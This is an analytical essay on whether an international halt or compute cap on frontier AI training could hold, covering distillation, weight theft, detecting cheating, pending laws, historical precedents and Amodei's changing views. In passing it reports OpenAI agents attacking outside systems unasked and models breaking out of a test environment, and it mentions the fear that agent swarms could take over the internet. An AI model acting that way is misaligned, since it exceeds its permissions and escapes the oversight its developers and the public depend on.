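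Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else used. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier through large-scale distillation of American models and loopholes in export controls. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and wants stricter controls, so it has a stake in that explanation. If distillation cut the compute required tenfold, the dangerous model would arrive about two years sooner. However, distillation works best for catching up, and during a halt there would be no better model to copy. Inspectors could also look for copied outputs in the training data of runs above 10²² FLOP.

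Anyone who downloads a trained model can skip pretraining. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had published the weights. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro for download that November. Nobody can recall published weights. The draft can only limit how much further anyone trains these models, which is why the 16-chip gap matters.

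Anyone who stole a model's weights would get round a compute limit completely, because they would need no training run. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that found all American AI data centres vulnerable to spying. During a long halt, the best model would remain a target for years. If thieves had a 10% chance of stealing it each year, they would have about a 65% chance of stealing it within ten years. The theft would only let them match the frontier, but more actors could then try to go beyond it.

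### Would anyone notice in time?

A halt can survive some cheating if other countries discover it before the cheater gains a decisive lead. Breaking MIRI's cap would not by itself give anyone such a lead, since many existing models already exceed it. The time available to discover the cheating is the time a cheater would need to get well beyond the best existing models, which nobody has measured.

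Plan A's forecasters think China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the 1.5% of chips they expect to go undetected. They assume a hidden project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. A decade would leave time to discover the project, and Plan A would be nearly complete by the end of it.

That estimate may be too optimistic for a halt like MIRI's. A hidden team would have fewer published ideas to borrow, but it would need less of a lead, because everyone who obeyed the treaty would have stopped advancing. In one year, 500,000 H100s could do about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP of training, some 16,000 times the cap.

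Detection might also be slow. If other countries had a 20% chance each year of discovering a hidden project, it would have a 64% chance of staying secret for two years but only an 11% chance of staying secret for ten. With detection that slow, an agreement would be fairly safe if a cheater needed a decade to gain an advantage, but very unsafe if it needed only two years. The Soviet germ-weapons programme stayed secret for longer than the decade that Plan A allows, though it did not need a steady supply of rare chips and megawatts of electricity.

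An open violation would be faster. If a country with a million H100s at registered sites expelled the inspectors, it could do 10²⁷ FLOP of training in 12 days. Everyone would know at once, but sanctions take longer than 12 days to have much effect, and the five days allowed for an explanation would use up almost half of that time. Scher and colleagues recognise this weakness. If countries destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they trust monitoring and the threat of force to be enough.

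### The law in December 2026

No government is known to cap the compute a company may use for training. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals on frontier AI from members of the US Congress. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but the model would already have been trained by then.

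The SAFE AI Act could do the most to stop a training run, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. It appears to be the bill announced on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

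Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, but Congress has not passed a ban. Any such ban needs a test that officials can apply before training starts, when nobody can be sure what a run will produce. To deal with this uncertainty, MIRI's draft presumes that every unauthorised run above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

Anthropic has circulated a weaker bill of its own. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

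The American chip rule that took effect on 19 November already requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It could delay a Chinese training run by denying a company the chips. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to such chips entirely. The rule does not limit American companies, so China is likely to see it as part of the race rather than a step towards a halt.

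Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that the compact would cover human oversight, reporting of risks and incidents, and independent checks. These are principles for governments to negotiate and are not yet binding. Even if every G20 country agreed to them, they would not stop a training run unless governments also wrote them into law.

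China already has binding AI rules. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes mandatory registration and testing of models, and calls the system the most extensive and detailed AI regulation in the world. The rules mainly govern services for the public, so they are better suited to stopping a release than a training run. Still, they suggest that the Chinese government could enforce a cap at home if it wanted one.

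It is less clear whether China wants a halt. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental work. If so, China would give up less than the United States by capping frontier training. But some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they are aiming for artificial general intelligence. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, which is a much smaller step than letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres. The Center for American Progress urged the two governments to start making more time for safety work at their meeting in September 2026, but neither appears to have publicly offered to cap its own training.

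## What the precedents prove about AI, and what they do not

Neither the United States nor China has offered to cap its own AI training, and many people expect that neither ever will. Some of them argue that every feasible technology gets built at least once, and supporters of a halt reply with examples of technologies that people chose not to build. One good example refutes the general claim, but it is much weaker evidence that a halt to AI could hold, because AI may lack whatever made restraint possible in that case.

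### The argument from precedent

Anthony Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, proposes an indefinite hard limit on how much compute developers may put into any one neural network. Aguirre is a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. He answers people who take AI's advance for granted by listing human cloning, germline engineering, eugenics and advanced biological weapons as technologies that humanity has chosen not to develop or to stop advancing.

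Of these, only human cloning is a good example of a technology that nobody has built. He Jiankui edited embryos, the Soviet Union built biological weapons, and many governments practised eugenics before giving it up. But Aguirre would keep existing AI and only refuse to go much further, so technologies that people built and then stopped advancing are a fair comparison for his proposal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI use more ordinary examples. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, and that every American state requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam. They think governments regulate medicine, housing and nuclear power far too much, but they take this as proof that governments can hold back things people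 want.

Hairdressing is a poor guide to AI because countries do not fear falling behind their rivals in it. Drug regulation is a better guide, but it mainly controls testing on people and sales, and the company has usually made the drug before the regulator decides anything.

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, made a similar case from history in a 2022 essay on slowing down AI. She also questioned whether developers are in an arms race, since nobody has a selfish reason to win if winning would kill them.

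Jeffrey Heninger, who studied geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials for AI Impacts, argues that preventing an innovation is easier than preventing its spread. Innovation needs skilled people, money and good institutions in the same place, and countries that flout international norms rarely attract them. For example, Russia and China approved Covid-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but in Heninger's view the West made better ones. Copying is easier because somebody has already worked out the design and shown that the technology is worth having.

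Nuclear weapons don't test Heninger's claim, because no government tried to stop the first bomb. They seem to contradict it because the first bomb was built and its spread was then slow. Asterisk notes that the bomb appeared in the same decade as the jet engine, the microwave oven and the electronic computer, nearly all of which spread around the world. A more serious problem for the claim is that AI already has two centres of innovation. If American companies stopped, nobody would have to move the work to China, because Chinese companies are already doing it, perhaps six to twelve months behind.

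The timing of the atomic bomb depended heavily on one government's choices. Several countries did nuclear research during the war, but only the United States turned its research into a production programme, which eventually took 0.4% of GDP, according to *Are you really in a race?*. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) offers a more deterministic view, in which a technical feat moves over time from impossible to inevitable, and the Manhattan Project began just as the bomb became possible. The two views are compatible if a government's choices can shift the date by years, which is all a temporary halt needs to do.

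### What AI lacks

Matthijs Maas, who compiled the longest list of restrained technologies, does not expect restraint over AI to be easy. He writes in Verfassungsblog that AI lacks, or has in weaker form, the features that helped actors hold back on their own: a long development period with no products to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He adds that AI also lacks many of the features that made international weapons bans possible.

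The largest difference is money. Nobody could sell a half-finished Pluto, whereas every generation of AI models brings in customers who help pay for the next. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. He also notes that AI shares fell in September after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. A halt would therefore hurt investors and perhaps the wider economy, and the people affected would lobby against it, while none of the weapons had a comparable group of defenders.

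Ownership is also more dispersed. At least five American companies and several Chinese ones work near the frontier of AI, though they are far fewer than the scientists who could edit an embryo.

AI may also become easier to improve as it advances, because developers now use models to do some of the research that produces better models. A working Concorde, by contrast, did little to help engineers build the next airliner. If one AI developer kept going during a halt, its lead might therefore grow faster the longer the others waited.

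David Sacks, an investor whom President Trump made his adviser on AI in 2025, objects that American restraint would give China the lead. Martin similarly describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. He also sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually invent whatever is possible. Anyone who believes this, he says, will find an indefinite pause impractical.

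The fatalism is the weaker part of this case, since human cloning and the ten-gigaton bomb give reason to doubt it. The objection about China does not depend on it, because a government may refuse to give up a technology it expects a rival to build, even if many others stay unbuilt.

Amodei's partial answer, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States can restrain China in other ways and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That may justify a delay of some months, but one of several years would use up the lead.

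Governments can also be wrong about whether they are in a race. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Hitler decided against a bomb programme in June 1942 for practical reasons. That was six months before the first chain reaction in Chicago, yet fear of a German bomb kept driving the American project. American leaders had no inspectors in Germany, so they could not safely have assumed that Germany had stopped. The Chinese government may likewise care less about superintelligence than Americans suppose.

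### What AI shares with restrained technologies

AI resembles nuclear weapons in ways that would help inspectors. Unlike embryo editing, the largest training runs need specialised chips from very few suppliers and sites that use a great deal of electricity.

Frontier AI could also have a substitute, as nearly all the restrained technologies did. Aguirre thinks people could get almost all the benefits they really want from systems no more capable than those of 2024 or slightly beyond. Yudkowsky and Soares would let people keep today's chatbots and would make exceptions for medical AI under supervision. Systems like these would plausibly be enough for most users. But an older model is a poor substitute for a company whose competitor sells a better one, so the substitute works only if the halt binds competitors too.

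Public aversion may also be growing. Aguirre cites polls in which a strong majority opposed building machines smarter than people. But answering a poll requires no sacrifice, and nobody knows how many of those people would give up a product they use every day.

### Amodei's changing view of a pause

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has revised his position several times in 2026. On 26 January he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026) discusses in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. In it, he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe was so simple that powerful AI almost emerged by itself from enough data and computation. He also thought that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped, and he saw no way to make them stop. He also wrote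 of a "trap", which Quartz identifies as the trillions of dollars at stake.

By September, Amodei (2026) was calling for a slowdown. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Even so, he did not want companies to halt training.

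Amodei also wrote that he had rejected earlier calls for a pause because models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared using a pause to study those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

龙 reports in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发* that in an interview broadcast on 13 September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejected a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would outlaw superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Amodei said a complete ban would mean never getting the medical breakthroughs he hoped for.

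Amodei's September essay also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. The reaction shows that the controls meant to make a slowdown safe for the United States also give China a reason to distrust the plan.

In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expected great benefits from it, and he believed companies could build it safely.

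Six days later, on 6 December, he wrote on social media that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China, then yes, we should do it". International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes him as calling the chances of such a pause "very low", especially of one that lasts, but adding that "we should try". He thought a global slowdown was more realistic, with democracies regulating their companies and restricting China's access to chips, and China slowing down somewhat because AI threatens the Communist Party's control. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he thought a global pause could give safety researchers at least another year or two.

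He has changed his position since January and now wants the slowdown he had called untenable. His position may have changed less between November and December than it seems. His worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause by democracies alone, and a global pause would remove it. But a global pause would also delay the benefits, so he seems to have decided that the extra time for safety work would be worth the delay.

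### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, before it has a deal. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

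Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety work needs. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably unavoidable. Amodei puts more weight on what American companies and lawmakers can do.

Biological weapons are a mixed precedent for stopping first. President Nixon renounced them almost two and a half years before countries began signing the convention banning them, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding its own programme. Nixon could go first because the United States had nuclear weapons to fall back on. It has no comparable fallback for AI, and if AI talks took as long, they would outlast a lead of six to twelve months. Lifland's plan therefore depends on fast talks, or on noticing early that they are failing.

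### Does one prototype end a halt?

A halt could survive its first violation, even if it were true that everything gets built once. Suppose a company secretly trained a model with ten times the permitted compute, inspectors found out a month later, and the company deleted the weights. The model would be gone and the halt could continue, although everyone would know that such a model was possible and some engineers would know how to make it. Efforts to limit nuclear weapons similarly continued after new countries tested them.

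The violation would be much worse if somebody had copied the weights before inspectors arrived, or if the company had used the model to get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. The model might also escape without human help, and OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July. In the worst case, the first sufficiently capable model would be like the first mirror bacterium, in that a single failure would be enough for disaster.

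Governments can leave room for error by setting a cap well below the level at which models become dangerous, as MIRI proposes. The first model built in violation of the cap would then probably not be dangerous, though nobody knows how large the margin needs to be.

Heninger's distinction matters more for AI than for most technologies. The bomb spread slowly partly because each new country had to make its own uranium or plutonium. A country that steals a model's weights does not have to train its own, so a halt that fails to prevent a dangerous model has a poor chance of containing it.

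### How long a pause has to last

Critics often argue against a permanent ban when the proposal is for a pause. Martin's doubts are about an indefinite pause, and Amodei's harshest criticism of a ban is of a permanent one. A pause of a few years is much less demanding. If a halt had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it would have an 81% chance of lasting two years, a 59% chance of lasting five, and only a 12% chance of lasting twenty.

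History is also a better guide to short pauses than to long ones. Heninger notes that most of the evidence is for global pauses of about fifty years, which makes it nearly useless for judging a ban meant to last a thousand. Several of the technologies in this record stayed unbuilt for decades, and even heritable gene editing waited about six years after CRISPR appeared. But hardly anyone lost money by waiting in those cases. Two years without a better AI model might cost the industry more than all the earlier cases cost the people who held back, so those long durations can't be applied directly to AI.

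A short pause may also achieve less than its length suggests. Lifland reports that, in his group's modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. If companies spent a two-year pause stockpiling chips and refining their algorithms, they could recover much of the lost time soon after it ended.

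Whether a few years are enough depends mostly on what safety researchers could do in that time. If Amodei is right that one or two years would greatly reduce the risk, a pause could be worthwhile even if it eventually failed. If the problem needs many years, as Lifland argues, a two-year pause would help mainly by giving governments time to agree on a longer one.

### Would fear of losing control be enough?

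The ten-gigaton bomb would have threatened its owner, which gave governments a selfish reason not to build it. An AI system that its developer could not control would also threaten its developer. Yudkowsky and Soares think this means the race has no prize, since nobody can use a superintelligence that kills everyone. They think people keep racing because they have not understood the threat.

A simple model shows when such fear would be enough. Suppose a country gains 1 if it builds superintelligence first, loses 1 if it comes second, and loses 9 if there is a catastrophe, whoever causes it. Let *p* be the chance that one country building alone causes a catastrophe.

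If its rival has stopped, a country that builds can expect (1 − *p*) − 9*p*, or 1 − 10*p*. Stopping is worth 0, so the country should stop if *p* is more than 10%.

If the rival builds regardless, staying out is worth −(1 − *p*) − 9*p*, or −1 − 8*p*. A country that joins the race is equally likely to come first or second, and those two payoffs average 0. Racing is therefore worth −9*q*, where *q* is the chance of catastrophe when both countries race. If racing adds no risk, *q* equals *p* and joining is always better. When *p* is 10%, staying out is better only if racing would push the risk above 20%.

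The numbers are invented, but they show that Martin's prisoner's dilemma depends on how large governments believe the risk is. Below a 10% risk, each country does better by building, whether or not the other builds. Above 10%, each would rather stop as long as the other stops too, which game theorists call a stag hunt. Countries then need reliable inspections more than heavy punishments.

The comparison with the bombs fails on the incentive to match a rival. A country would have gained nothing by matching a rival's cobalt bomb, since a second one would only have added to the fallout, but a country that fears a rival's superintelligence may think its own would be safer, or may want to get there first. Grace's point that a race that kills the winner has no prize holds fully only if everyone in the race expects to die.

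The danger from the bombs was also easier to agree on. Physicists could calculate how far fallout would spread, and tests had shown its effects. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance of losing control of a future AI system. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is nearly certain with present methods. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and his reason to continue depends on that estimate. As long as developers disagree this much, the most optimistic one has the least reason to stop.
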